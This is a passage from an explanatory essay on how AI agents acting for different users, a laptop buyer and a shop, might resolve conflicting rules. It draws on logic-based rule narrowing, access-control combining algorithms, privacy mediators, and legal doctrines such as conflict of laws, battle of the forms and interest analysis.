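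Suppose Ana's record rule has to give way. Ben's rule has three conditions: the one keeping the record is his shop, the conversation is about a sale, and it is no more than 90 days old. Reversing each of them produces three narrower versions of Ana's rule:

- Nobody except Ben's shop may keep a record of a conversation with Ana.
- Nobody may keep a record of a conversation with Ana that isn't about a sale.
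- Nobody may keep a record of a conversation with Ana for more than 90 days.

The software keeps all three versions. Together they forbid everything Ana's original rule forbade, except that Ben's shop may keep her sales conversations for 90 days. Ana also gains a little, because her narrowed rule requires the shop to delete those conversations on day 91, which Ben's rule did not require.

If Ben's rule has to give way, the result is simpler. His shop keeps every sales conversation for 90 days except those with Ana.

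This is more precise than deleting a whole rule, but one side still loses everything in dispute. The software removes exactly the part of one rule that overlaps with the other, so it would never produce the compromise in which Ben keeps the conversation for seven days.

Narrowing also does not determine whose rule should give way. An earlier version of the method always narrowed prohibitions, to leave agents as many options as possible. Ana's prohibitions would then always give way to conflicting obligations or permissions, and Ben could win by writing his wishes as obligations. The later version uses a list of policies that specify which of two rules to narrow and under what conditions. Kollingbaum and colleagues assume that someone has settled these policies beforehand.

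The software also keeps a history of every change. If Ana withdraws her rule, the software returns to the point before she added it and reapplies all the later rules, so Ben's rule recovers its full scope. This is useful when users change their instructions partway through a negotiation.

For simplicity, the method uses one shared list of everyone's rules, though its designers say that software could also split the list up. Ana can safely put her record rule on a shared list, but not her $600 limit, because Ben's agent would read it.

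### Three classic priorities

Lawyers traditionally choose between conflicting rules in one of three ways. The rule from the higher authority wins (*lex superior*), the later rule wins (*lex posterior*), or the more specific rule wins (*lex specialis*). Designers of software agents have borrowed all three. These methods work well enough within one organisation or one person's instructions, but much less well between independent users.

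**Higher authority.** In 1824 the US Supreme Court upheld a steamboat operator's licence from Congress against a monopoly that New York had granted, because federal law ranks above state law. Neither Ana nor Ben has authority over the other, even if Ben's shop is bigger than Ana's household or his agent runs on a better model.

Authority still helps within each rule set. If a shop assistant tells Ben's agent to skip the records and Ben tells it to keep them, the agent should follow Ben. Authority also helps when a law binds both users, since neither can outrank the law.

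When one person gives two incompatible instructions, the later one is usually better evidence of what they want now, but when two people give them, the order is no evidence of whose rule matters more. Suppose Ben set his record policy last year and Ana wrote her instructions this morning. If the later rule takes priority, Ana's wins. Ben can respond by having his agent reissue the policy at the start of every chat, and Ana's agent can then reissue hers, so the outcome depends on who reissued their rule last.

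This priority is most useful for instructions from a single user, and Olson and colleagues have worked out in detail how to apply it. Their calculus is deontic, meaning it deals with duties and permissions, and defeasible, meaning new information can overturn its conclusions. It relies on the fact that an obligation extends to more general acts (someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection), while a prohibition extends to more specific ones (someone who may not cook may not cook vegetables).

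Suppose Ana tells her agent not to share any documents, and later tells it to send Ben her student card. Under the calculus, the later instruction creates an exception for the card and leaves the ban on other documents in place. If she gives the same instructions in the opposite order, the later ban cancels the earlier instruction, and the agent should not send the card. An agent that always preferred the more specific rule would send it in both cases.

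Olson and colleagues go further and call the priority for specific rules a red herring. They prove that when the specific rule wins no matter which rule came first, the two rules never conflicted. For example, "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" are compatible, because the cook can make something else. When two rules do conflict, the later one wins.

I'd be wrong to apply that conclusion to every rule set, because many rules have no meaningful order.

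A user who writes ten instructions in one message doesn't usually mean the later ones to override the earlier ones. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, quotes an example from the philosopher John Horty: don't eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, eat it with your fingers. If an etiquette book printed the general rule second, the calculus would treat it as cancelling the asparagus exception because it came later. By contrast, courts often presume that an earlier specific statute still applies after a later general one is passed.

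Giving priority to the more specific rule is useful within a rule set that someone wrote all at once, because an exception would be pointless if the general rule always took priority. It also helps with a contract that both sides have accepted. If Ana and Ben agree on a special clause about Ana's conversation, that clause should override the shop's standard terms.

Before Ana and Ben have agreed on anything, giving priority to the more specific rule doesn't settle their conflict over records, because their rules overlap and neither contains the other. Ben's agent could change that by reading Ana's rule and adding a more specific one, "keep conversations with Ana about used laptops". Ana's agent could then add a rule about used laptops on Tuesdays. Software can draft such rules almost instantly, and a rule's narrowness is evidence only of how it was drafted.

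Ana and Ben could agree in advance to use one of these priorities. Boer and Sileno (2026) point out in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that a group can settle conflicts this way only if its members can agree on the priorities and continue to accept the results. They also observe that people ordinarily live under many systems of rules at once, from traffic law to the customs of one office. Two strangers' agents may have no such system in common.

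### Combining permissions and refusals

Computer systems already combine policies from different sources to decide who may open a file or change a database. XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for such decisions published by OASIS. It has four possible results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no policy covers the request, and Indeterminate when the software can't reach a decision, for instance because information is missing.

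If several policies apply, a combining algorithm turns their results into one. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* explains that under deny-overrides, a single Deny refuses the request, however many policies permit it. Permit-overrides grants the request if any policy permits it, even if others deny it. First-applicable takes the result of the first policy in the list that gives one. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list a fourth standard algorithm, only-one-applicable, which returns an error if more than one policy applies.

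To apply these to the conflict over the record, the software can check either whether Ben's shop may keep the conversation or whether the shop may delete it within 90 days. Ana's policy denies keeping it and permits deleting it, and Ben's does the reverse.

| Algorithm | May the shop keep the record? | May the shop delete the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | No | No |
| Permit-overrides | Yes | Yes |
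| First-applicable, Ana's policy first | No | Yes |
| First-applicable, Ben's policy first | Yes | No |
| Only-one-applicable | Error | Error |

Deny-overrides forbids the shop both to keep the record and to delete it, which is impossible. The outcome would depend on whether the software checked for permission to keep the record or to delete it. Permit-overrides allows both, so Ben gets his way because he controls the storage. First-applicable at least gives consistent answers, but it favors the user whose policy comes first, and someone has to choose the order. Only-one-applicable arguably gives the most accurate result, because it returns an error when two policies apply and leaves the decision to someone else.

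Deny-overrides works much better for returns. Ana's policy denies a sale without a right of return and Ben's denies a sale with one, so the software refuses both and the laptop isn't sold. Neither user has broken a rule. Refusing is a safe default when doing nothing is acceptable to both sides, as it is with a purchase, but not when doing nothing also breaks someone's rule.

Permit-overrides is also risky when a policy can't be evaluated. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, a Permit prevails even if another policy returned Indeterminate. If a fault stopped the software from evaluating Ana's policy, Ben's permission would prevail even if her policy forbade the action.

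ITU (2013), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published an edition of the standard with eight current algorithms and four legacy versions. All of them use only the policies' results or order, which makes them fast and predictable. They don't take into account how badly a refusal would affect Ana or Ben.

### Treating rules as arguments

Argumentation is a branch of logic that treats claims as arguments, some of which attack others, and looks for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Joyce applied it to norms in a master's dissertation. Each norm becomes a point on a graph, and a line joins any two norms that conflict. The software colours the points so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. It scores each colour, for example by how often its norms outrank the norms they conflict with, and keeps the norms of the highest-scoring colour.

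A more advanced version also keeps the other colours, but narrows their norms wherever they conflict with a norm already accepted. If one norm requires an agent to work from 9:00 to 17:00 and another requires lunch from 12:00 to 13:00, giving priority to lunch leaves work from 9:00 to 12:00 and 13:00 to 17:00.

Joyce tested the simpler versions on random sets of 16 norms. When the software chose the largest colour, it kept about as many norms as an earlier method that searched for the largest conflict-free set, and more than a method that dropped norms at random. Joyce didn't test the versions that narrow norms.

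Keeping as many rules as possible makes sense when one organisation wrote them all, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts between Ana's and Ben's. They have six rules, with one conflict over records and one over returns. The largest sets without conflicts have four rules each, made up of both price rules and one rule from each conflict. There are four such sets. Ana wins both conflicts in one, Ben wins both in another, and each wins one conflict in the other two. The colouring algorithm that Joyce used breaks ties arbitrarily, so the winner could depend on which rule the software processed first.

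Counting rules is also easy to exploit. Ben could split his record rule into one rule for the text, one for the times and one for the prices offered. Ana's single rule would then conflict with three of his, and the software would keep more rules by dropping hers. Joyce's method can use any of the three classic priorities instead of a count, but these cause other problems between independent users.

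Joyce proves that the surviving rules always form an admissible set, which means they don't conflict and they counter every attack on them. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Joyce assumes that conflicting rules always attack each other, so each rule automatically counters any rule that attacks it. A set in which Ana wins every conflict is therefore as admissible as one in which Ben does.

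Another system, which *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) introduced, leaves ranking until last. Jiminy, named after the cricket in *Pinocchio*, gives moral advice to an artificial agent whose actions affect several stakeholders. The stakeholders can't join a discussion every time the agent has to act, so the software represents each one's norms and argues on their behalf. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes its three steps, which might go as follows for Ana and Ben:

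1. Jiminy compares the stakeholders' arguments, which may already resolve the problem. If Ben wants records only in case a customer disputes a sale, his argument fails for conversations that end without one.
2. It combines their norms, in case they resolve the problem together. Ben may have a rule that a signed receipt settles disputes, and Ana may have one that allows receipts. Together these rules make the full record unnecessary.
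3. If neither step works, it uses rules about the context to decide which stakeholder takes precedence.

The first two steps are the most promising for independent users because they may produce a solution without ranking anyone. But besides the rules, Jiminy needs Ben's reason for wanting the record, and Ben may not want to tell Ana's side or may give a false reason. The last step again raises the question of who wrote the ranking. The designer of a smart home can rank the people its system serves, but no one is in a position to rank a buyer and a shop.

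### Privacy conflicts over shared photos

Social media users face a similar problem when a photo shows several friends who disagree about who should see it. Usually the person who uploads the photo decides. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, argued that this ignores everyone else, and that giving each person a veto ignores how willing friends are to compromise. They designed a mediator, a program that estimates how much each person minds and proposes a solution.

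In their example, Alice and Bob appear in a photo. Bob wants Eve and Frank to see it and Alice doesn't. The mediator estimates each person's willingness to give way, from 0 to 1, as

W = ½ × [(5 − I)/(5 + I) + (5 − S)/(5 + S)]

where S is how sensitive the photo is for that person and I is how much the decision about this particular viewer matters to them. Both run from 0 to 5. The mediator doesn't ask for either number. It infers S from how close a friend has to be before the person would share the photo, and I from how far the viewer's closeness departs from that standard. For Alice's decision about Eve, S is 2 and I is 1, so W is about 0.55. Anything above 0.5 counts as high.

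The mediator then applies three rules:

- If everyone's willingness is high, the majority decides, and the uploader breaks a tie.
- If only people on one side have low willingness, that side gets its way.
- If people on both sides have low willingness, the viewer doesn't get to see the photo.

Bob's willingness to exclude Eve, his best friend, is only 0.34, so Alice gives way and Eve sees the photo. For Frank, Alice's willingness is 0.43 and Bob's is 0.71, so Bob gives way and Frank doesn't see it. Alice and Bob each get their way on the decision they care about more, which none of the classic priorities would reliably achieve.

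Such and Criado tested the mediator with 50 participants, who each considered ten situations. Participants imagined being in a photo and chose who should see it. After learning that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer, they said whether they would give way. The mediator matched their answers more often than earlier methods did.

This is decent evidence about how friends behave, but the participants had nothing real at stake and no actual friend to argue with. The study also doesn't show what would happen if people tried to manipulate the mediator, which the formula makes easy. Someone who sets their policy to share a photo with nobody gets the maximum S of 5, which makes the second fraction zero. W then can't exceed 0.5, so the mediator always counts that person as unwilling and hides the photo from everyone. A strict enough policy therefore gives the person who sets it the veto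 that Such and Criado wanted to avoid. Friends may rarely do this to each other, but Ana and Ben aren't friends, so they have less reason to hold back.

The rule for cases where both sides are unwilling also needs care outside photo sharing. Hiding the photo is sensible because the friends can share it later, but they can't make someone forget it. In the laptop sale, the same caution seems to support both sides, since Ana can't take back a leaked record and Ben can't recover a deleted one if he needs it in a dispute.

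The mediator's procedure applies to AI agents better than its formula does. It holds the photo back while a conflict remains, and its solution takes effect only if everyone involved accepts it. Otherwise, they have to negotiate for themselves. So nobody's rule is overridden without their consent, but the mediator can't end a deadlock if Ana and Ben both refuse.

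## Choosing one rule set to govern the dealing

Courts have long dealt with conflicts between rule makers who have no authority over each other. When an Italian company and a British one dispute a contract, Italian and English law may produce opposite results, and neither law ranks above the other. The court assigns the question to one legal system and applies that system's rules, without merging the two laws or judging which is better. The branch of law that governs this choice is called conflict of laws or private international law. For agents, the equivalent would be to select one user's rules to govern a question and set the other user's rules aside.

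In *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, Markovich shows how this differs from a priority ordering. An ordinary rule has the form (a, x), meaning that in situation a, somebody must do x. A conflict-of-laws rule has the form (A, N), where A is a whole class of cases and N is a whole legal system. For example, a rule might assign every inheritance case to the law of the dead person's country. Countries treat each other's legal systems as equals, so a court has no ranking of them and must choose by the facts of the case.

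### How a court gets from a dispute to a law

Dung and Sartor (2011), in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, give the example of an Italian pasta maker that fails to deliver to an English company because bad weather held up its flour. Their contract contains a clause choosing US law. The English company sues, and the case goes through these steps:

1. **Who decides?** A court checks whether its country's courts may hear the case (jurisdiction) and whether it is the right court within that country (competence). European rules send this case to Italy, where the pasta maker is based.
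2. **What kind of question is it?** Lawyers call this characterisation. A claim for undelivered goods is a question of contract, while a car accident would fall into a different class with its own rule.
3. **Which connecting factor applies?** A connecting factor is a fact that ties a question to one legal system, such as a person's home or the place of an accident. For contracts, the parties' own choice comes first.
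4. **Which law results?** The Italian judge applies US law. The pasta maker has to pay damages, although Italian law might have excused it.
5. **Do that law's own references count?** US law includes rules about when to apply foreign law, and the judge has to know whether to follow them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, now sets the rules for deciding which country's law governs a contract in every member state except Denmark. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law for all or part of their contract. If they haven't chosen, article 4 applies the law of the seller's home country to a sale of goods, the law of the provider's home country to a service, and the law of the country where the land is to a sale of land. For contracts not on its list, it applies the law of the home country of the party that carries out the "characteristic performance",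 usually the side that does something other than pay.

Characterisation matters because Rome I doesn't cover everything connected with a contract. It excludes the parties' dealings before the contract and the question of whether an agent could bind its principal. Ana and Ben's conflict over records starts before any sale, so even a real court might apply a different law to it than to the sale.

Rome I also has a special rule for consumers. If Ben's shop directs its business to Ana's country, her country's law governs the purchase unless they choose another law. A connecting factor can therefore favor the weaker side without anyone comparing the two laws.

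Choosing the law by a fixed factor is predictable but sometimes leads to a law that has little to do with the case. In 1992 a Dutch court applied Dutch law to the sale of a paper press because the seller was Dutch, although the buyer was French, a French agent had arranged the deal and all the documents were in French. By contrast, in a dispute between the band Oasis and a German concert organiser, an English court applied German law because it found closer links to Germany, although the band gave the characteristic performance, which pointed to England. Dung and Sartor use these cases to illustrate two readings of the treaty that preceded Rome I. The regulation now allows a departure from the fixed factor only where the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

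### When one law refers to another

Markovich illustrates the last step with the real case of Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France and became a French citizen. When he died, his siblings claimed his house in Hungary. Under Hungarian rules, the inheritance fell under the law of his nationality, which was French. But under French rules, real estate fell under the law of the place where it stood, which was Hungarian. If each country's law includes its rules about when to apply foreign law, the question can pass back and forth between them forever.

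This reference back is called renvoi. Hungary generally applied only the foreign rules that directly settled the question. It made an exception where the foreign law referred back to Hungary, so Hungarian inheritance law decided who got the house. Under the simpler rule in Article 20 of Rome I, the court ignores the conflict-of-laws rules of whichever country's law the regulation selects.

Considerate users could easily create the same loop. Suppose Ana's instructions were "on storage, follow the policy of whoever stores the data", and Ben's were "on customer data, follow the customer's wishes". Each rule set refers the agents to the other. The agents could stop the loop by following only the first reference, but the result would then depend on whose rules they started with. Starting with Ana's would lead to Ben's 90 days, and starting with Ben's would lead to Ana's ban on records. The agents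 therefore also need to agree on whose rules to start with.

### Putting the steps into software

Dung and Sartor built a modular logical model of these steps. Each country has separate modules for jurisdiction, competence, choice of law and its ordinary rules, plus a top module that runs the process. A module can query another without adopting its contents.

In the worked example, a British software supplier, Jones, sues an Italian customer, Rossi, in Bologna for not paying. Their contract sets compensation of €20,000 but doesn't say which country's law applies. The top module queries the Italian jurisdiction module, which determines that Italy may hear the case because Rossi is based there. The competence module confirms that Bologna is the right court. The choice-of-law module then queries a module for the European treaty on contracts, which determines that Jones gives the characteristic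 performance and has its main business in the UK. The top module therefore queries the UK's ordinary rules and concludes that Rossi owes the full amount. An Italian rule would have let the judge reduce an excessive sum, but the software never queries it, so the two rules don't come into conflict.

This design could suit agents better than a shared list of everyone's rules. Ben's agent could ask Ana's module whether a seven-day return period is acceptable without seeing her $600 limit. The module would still need to restrict which questions it answers, because an agent that is allowed to ask about $590, $600 and $610 can soon work out the limit.

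Dung and Sartor raised this possibility themselves but left it to later research. In their example, an agent from one online marketplace buys from an agent that belongs to another, and each marketplace has its own regulations. People could agree which marketplace's authorities decide a dispute and whose rules those authorities apply, instead of writing common rules or ranking the marketplaces. This would govern the agents "without recourse to a central regulatory agency".

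Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Private International Law*, made the model more general using defeasible logic. Their rules can connect one legal system to another:

r: aᵢ ⇒ⱼ bⱼ

A norm of system j can depend on system i, so that if a holds in system i, then b holds in system j. For example, Ana's rule set might include the rule "if the policy of Ben's shop counts a laptop as refurbished, my agent must ask for a warranty". The duty to ask for a warranty comes from Ana's rule set, even though Ben's policy determines whether the laptop counts as refurbished.

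A meta-rule brings a rule into a system:

s: pₖ ⇒ (r: aᵢ ⇒ⱼ bⱼ)

A meta-rule can have the form "if p holds in system k, then system j may use rule r". Suppose k is a set of terms that Ana and Ben have both accepted, and p is the statement that the shop's policy governs storage. If p holds in k, Ana's agent (j) may apply the rule "if the shop counts this as a sales conversation, it may keep it for 90 days" (r). Without those accepted terms, Ben's policy is only information about what his shop will do.

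Rules and meta-rules can conflict, so the logic must also rank them by strength. Governatori and colleagues provide efficient ways to work out what follows from such a ranking, but someone still has to write the ranking.

In *Arg-tuProlog*, Calegari, Contissa and colleagues built a working tool for human disputes, based on Dung and Sartor's modules. They tested it on a fictional defendant who lives in Rome. When his business was also in Rome, the tool assigned the case to the court there. When they moved his business to Sofia, it returned both the Italian and the Bulgarian court, exposing the overlap. Nobody seems to have built a comparable system for AI agents with different users. Markovich recommends the method for AI systems with several stakeholders, such as those that Jiminy advises, but doesn't develop the idea. Legal scholars have mostly asked instead which country's law applies to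 AI. Pinheiro's *Law Applicable to International AI Torts* (2026), for instance, addresses this question for harm caused by AI systems.

Today's language models could probably apply a choice-of-law rule without special software. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska law doesn't. In some versions the judge sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident. In others the judge sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

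GPT-5 picked the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges also seemed to dislike the result under Kansas law, since they applied its limit in 31% of cases although the correct answer required it in 46%. Some of these departures may not be errors, because South Dakota's test leaves room for judgement and judges may have thought a fair result mattered more than a strict reading. But the experiment suggests that models can follow a clear rule very reliably, so the difficult part for agents will be getting their users to accept one. GPT-5 also had an easier job than Ana's agent would have, because it played a neutral judge who was given both sides' arguments and the relevant law, and it had no client who wanted to win.

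### Connecting factors for agents

There is no established list of connecting factors for agents' dealings, but three facts seem like reasonable candidates.

| Connecting factor | Questions it could settle | Whose rules would govern the laptop sale | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs | Packing, delivery, returns | Ben's | It nearly always favors sellers |
| Whose data is involved | Recording, sharing, deletion | Ana's | The conversation contains Ben's offers too |
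| Who bears the loss | Faults, returns | Ana's if the laptop is faulty, Ben's if she changes her mind | The agents may not know the cause in advance |

(The owner of the site where the agents meet is another candidate, but owners usually impose terms of their own.)

Using a single factor to decide whose rules govern the whole deal would be simple, but one user's rules would prevail on every question. If the seller's rules always governed, Ben could keep the conversation and refuse returns. Article 3 of Rome I allows the parties to choose different laws for different parts of a contract. Ana and Ben could similarly agree that questions about data fall under the rules of the person the data concerns, and questions about returns under the seller's. The shop would then keep no record of the conversation under Ana's rule, and she would have no right of return under Ben's.

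This gives each of them one win without anyone having to rank their rules or estimate how much they care. The agents also need to reveal only the two rules in question.

But splitting a deal by issue can cause problems, because people's rules sometimes depend on each other. Ben might accept returns if he could keep a record of what the shop had promised, but insist on final sales if he couldn't. Ana might accept a final sale only if she had written evidence that the seller called the battery new. The split gives them a final sale with no record, which perhaps neither would have chosen. One user's rules should therefore govern all the issues that are linked, so the users have to say which ones are.

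The split also doesn't free Ana's agent from her return rule. She must have agreed to the split herself, or given the agent power to agree to it.

### Agreeing on a rule set in advance

The simplest connecting factor is an agreement between the users. Businesses that expect to trade repeatedly can sign one before their agents start. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, are preparing model terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, working draft, May 2026) describes a framework agreement as a "private rulebook" for later deals between automated systems.

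Under the draft, neither business may challenge a contract merely because no person reviewed it, and each bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The businesses can also agree on exceptions for unexpected outcomes, which one option defines as actions that depart from the limits the user set. If both businesses choose that option, a buyer whose agent exceeds its price limit may be able to get out of the purchase, so the seller would have good reason to ask about limits beforehand. None of the draft's four terms assigns particular questions to one side's rules, but a framework agreement could add a list that does.

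*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations also agree on what their words mean, even ordinary ones such as "delivery", and on an authoritative way to resolve disputes. Otherwise, each principal can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and nobody can start repairing the damage. Ana and Ben would at least need to agree on what "record" means. If Ben's shop deletes the transcript but keeps a summary, he may think he has followed her rule.

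But Ana is buying only one laptop, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner warn that a framework agreement usually costs too much to arrange for a single transaction. She would need a standard list that many shops already accept. Her agent could propose it by name in its first message, and Ben's agent could accept it, reject it or suggest another.

That first exchange raises the question of what counts as acceptance. Suppose Ben's policy states that anyone who continues chatting agrees to all the shop's rules. Under Ben's rules, Ana's agent has agreed as soon as it sends a second message. Under Article 10 of Rome I, a court normally uses the law named in a contract to judge whether the contract is valid, but if that would be unreasonable, a party can rely on the law of its home country to show that it never consented. For agents, this protection should probably be the normal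 rule, so Ana's own instructions should determine whether her agent could accept Ben's rules on her behalf.

The users also need to agree on the point in time that determines which rules apply. Rome I uses a party's residence when it concluded the contract, so a later move doesn't change the governing law. Likewise, if Ana accepts Ben's rules on returns, the version in force when she accepts should apply. Otherwise Ben could add a restocking fee after her agent had agreed.

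### When both sides send their own terms

Businesses often send each other standard terms instead of negotiating. A buyer's order form might allow returns, while the seller's confirmation rules them out. If the goods arrive and the buyer pays, there is clearly a deal, but it's uncertain whose terms apply. Lawyers call this problem the battle of the forms, and there are two main ways to resolve it. It is probably the closest existing match for two agents that each arrive with fixed rules.

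Under the last-shot rule, the terms sent last govern the contract. This follows from one reading of the CISG, a United Nations convention on international sales between businesses. Under article 19, reproduced in CISG-online's *Art. 19 CISG*, a reply that changes an offer rejects it and makes a new one. Small changes become part of the contract unless the other side objects promptly, but changes to matters such as price, quality or delivery don't count as small. Suppose Ana's firm orders the laptop from abroad with a right of return, and Ben's agent replies "accepted, no returns". If that change is important enough to make the reply a new offer, Ana's agent accepts Ben's terms by paying.

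Under the knock-out rule, conflicting terms cancel each other, and the contract consists of whatever the two forms have in common. Article 2.1.22 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, takes this approach (UNILEX, *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*). Either side can avoid this by clearly stating, in advance or soon afterwards, that it doesn't want a contract on that basis.

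American law has a more complicated version in section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Additional Terms in Acceptance or Confirmation* (2014), Ben's confirmation can count as an acceptance even though it contains a new or different term, unless it expressly makes acceptance depend on Ana's agreement to that term. If it does and she doesn't agree, the forms don't create a contract. But if he ships the laptop and she pays for it, their conduct does. That contract contains the terms on which the forms agree, plus the Code's default rules.

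When Ben's confirmation does count as an acceptance, the result can depend on small differences between state laws. New York treats "additional" terms as proposals, which become part of the contract automatically only if both parties are merchants and the terms don't change it materially. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-207* applies this rule to "additional or different" terms. Ben's ban on returns is a different term because it contradicts Ana's order. In Massachusetts it would be only a proposal, and Ana, who isn't a merchant, could keep her right of return. The result in New York is unclear because its wording omits "different".

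Countries disagree about which solution is best. *The Hague solution on choice-of-law clauses in conflicting standard terms* (Kadner Graziano, 2017) lists England, China and Russia among those that use the last shot, and France, Germany, Austria and Poland among those that use a knock-out. Courts and scholars also disagree about whether article 19 of the CISG requires the last shot or permits a knock-out.

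The last-shot rule would be a poor choice for agents because each agent could keep resending its user's terms. Giving priority to the later rule would have the same problem.

The knock-out rule seems fairer, but its result depends on what replaces the rules it removes. If both return rules drop out of the laptop sale, American sales law generally lets Ana reject a laptop that doesn't match the contract, but not return a sound one because she has changed her mind. Ben therefore gets most of what he wanted. If both record rules drop out and no law or default rule covers the matter, Ben's shop can do as it likes because it controls the storage. A knock-out rule for agents would need its own set of defaults, and those would largely decide which user gets their way.

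Another problem is that a knock-out will often end the deal if most users' rules are hard. An instruction such as "never buy without a right of return" works like the clear objection that the UNIDROIT Principles allow, because Ana's agent can't agree to a contract without that term.

Sometimes each side's form chooses a different governing law. Kadner Graziano explains how the Hague Principles, a set of model rules from 2015, resolve this conflict. A court looks at how each chosen law would settle a battle of the forms. If the same form would prevail under both laws, the law named in that form applies. If different forms would prevail, or if the conflicting terms would be discarded under either law, the court treats the parties as having made no choice and uses an ordinary connecting factor.

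When both users' rules cover which rule set should govern, their agents could check whether the two sets agree. Suppose Ana's rules on storage defer to any shop that encrypts its records, and Ben's rules give priority to shops that do so. If Ben's shop encrypts its records, his storage policy governs under both rule sets. If each rule set gives priority to itself, the two claims cancel out and the agents move to another factor, such as whose data is involved, so a user gains nothing by writing "my rules always win."

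### Users are not countries

Conflict of laws developed around places, such as the country where a house stands or an accident happens. But an agent's conversation may pass through servers in several countries, and its user may not know which. Physical location would be a bad basis for choosing the rules that govern agents' dealings, because a company can change it without changing anything that matters to the other side. Lawmakers have already dealt with this problem for digital assets such as cryptocurrency. *5th German Conference for Young Researchers in Private International Law in Heidelberg* reports that the Uniform Commercial Code applies the chosen law if there is one, and otherwise the law of the District of Columbia. The UNIDROIT Principles on digital assets also start with the chosen law and end with a fixed fallback. Agents could do the same, so the lack of territory is probably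 the easiest of these difficulties to overcome.

The lack of a court is a harder problem. In a real case, the first step settles which judge will hear it, and that judge applies one country's conflict-of-laws rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents on the open internet that deal with each other through improvised channels, with no shared norms and no mechanism for resolving disputes. In that setting, each agent would use its own user's rules to decide whose rules apply. Ana and Ben could sue each other in an ordinary court, but few people would sue over a used laptop. A court also wouldn't treat either rule set as a legal system. Rome I lets parties write private rules into their contract, but some country's law still governs that contract.

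Users' rules also deserve less deference than countries' laws. When an Italian judge applies English law to an Italian buyer, that law had to work for English buyers as well as sellers, so it probably balances their interests. Ben wrote his returns policy purely as a seller. He also left gaps that a legal system would fill. If the agents choose Ben's rules to govern delivery and he has no rule about late parcels, they can't use his rules to settle a dispute about one. It is therefore safer for agents to apply existing rules to narrow questions, and defaults to the rest, than to adopt a user's whole rule set.

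Finally, a party may arrange the facts so that a favorable rule set applies. This resembles forum shopping, in which a person sues in whichever country is likely to give the best result. Markovich asks what would have happened if Farkas's partner had started the inheritance case in France. Ben could call his chat records "payment evidence" instead of customer data to move them into a class that his own rules govern. He could also sell through a second company with a harsher returns policy.

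Clear definitions and facts that both agents can check would limit this. Rome I uses a single test for a company's habitual residence, its place of central administration, because with several tests the parties couldn't foresee which law would apply. A strict factor is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't account for why either user has a rule. It would apply Ana's ban on records even if she had written it only to stop advertisers and Ben needed the record to honor a warranty. Some American courts avoid results like this by comparing the purposes of the conflicting laws before choosing between them, a method called interest analysis.

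## Comparing what each rule protects

Brainerd Currie, an American law professor, developed interest analysis in the 1950s and early 1960s. American courts at the time usually chose which law to apply based on where something had happened, such as where the parties had made a contract. Currie thought the place was often a matter of chance. He argued that a court should work out the purpose of each law and then ask whether applying it to the case would serve that purpose.

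Vázquez and Bogue, in *Choice of Law as Statutory Interpretation* (2025), explain the method through one of Currie's own examples, an 1878 dispute between parties from Maine and Massachusetts. Massachusetts law did not enforce contracts made by married women, while Maine law did. Currie asked which married women the Massachusetts legislature wanted to protect, and answered that it must have been those from Massachusetts. By the same reasoning, Maine enforced such contracts for the benefit of creditors from Maine. So it matters where the woman and the creditor live, but not where they sign:

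| Home of the married woman | Home of the creditor | Whose purpose is at stake? | Type of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts's | False conflict |
| Maine | Maine | Maine's | False conflict |
| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | True conflict |
| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | Unprovided-for case |

In a false conflict, two laws differ, but at most one of them has a purpose that applies to the case. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the Supreme Court of California described several real examples, including one in which a car from Ohio and a car from California collided in Missouri, killing two people. Missouri limited damages for a death to $25,000, and the other two states had no limit. Missouri's limit was meant to protect defendants from Missouri. Nobody in the case came from there, so the court applied Ohio law without undermining the limit's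 purpose.

In a true conflict, applying either law would defeat the purpose of the other. In one case, a Nevada casino allegedly kept serving a drunk customer, who then drove into California and injured someone. California law let the victim sue the casino because it aimed to protect people on the state's roads, while Nevada law did not allow the suit because it aimed to protect the state's bars from heavy liability.

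Sometimes neither law's purpose applies to the case. In *Erwin v. Thomas*, an Oregon driver injured a man from Washington, and the man's wife sued for the loss of his companionship. Washington barred such claims to protect Washington defendants, while Oregon allowed them so that Oregon wives could be compensated. According to LexPlug's *Erwin v. Thomas*, the Oregon court applied its own law because neither state had a vital interest. A dissenting judge complained that this let a Washington resident get around her own state's law. In *The Return of the Unprovided-For Case*, Green (2017) calls such cases an embarrassment for interest analysis, because a method that relies on the laws' purposes gives no answer when no purpose is at stake.

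### What two lawmakers would agree to

Currie thought a court facing a true conflict should apply its own state's law. He didn't think judges should decide which of two legislatures had the more important policy. In 1963 William Baxter, another American law professor, proposed a different test called comparative impairment. The court applies the law whose purpose would be harmed more if the court set it aside.

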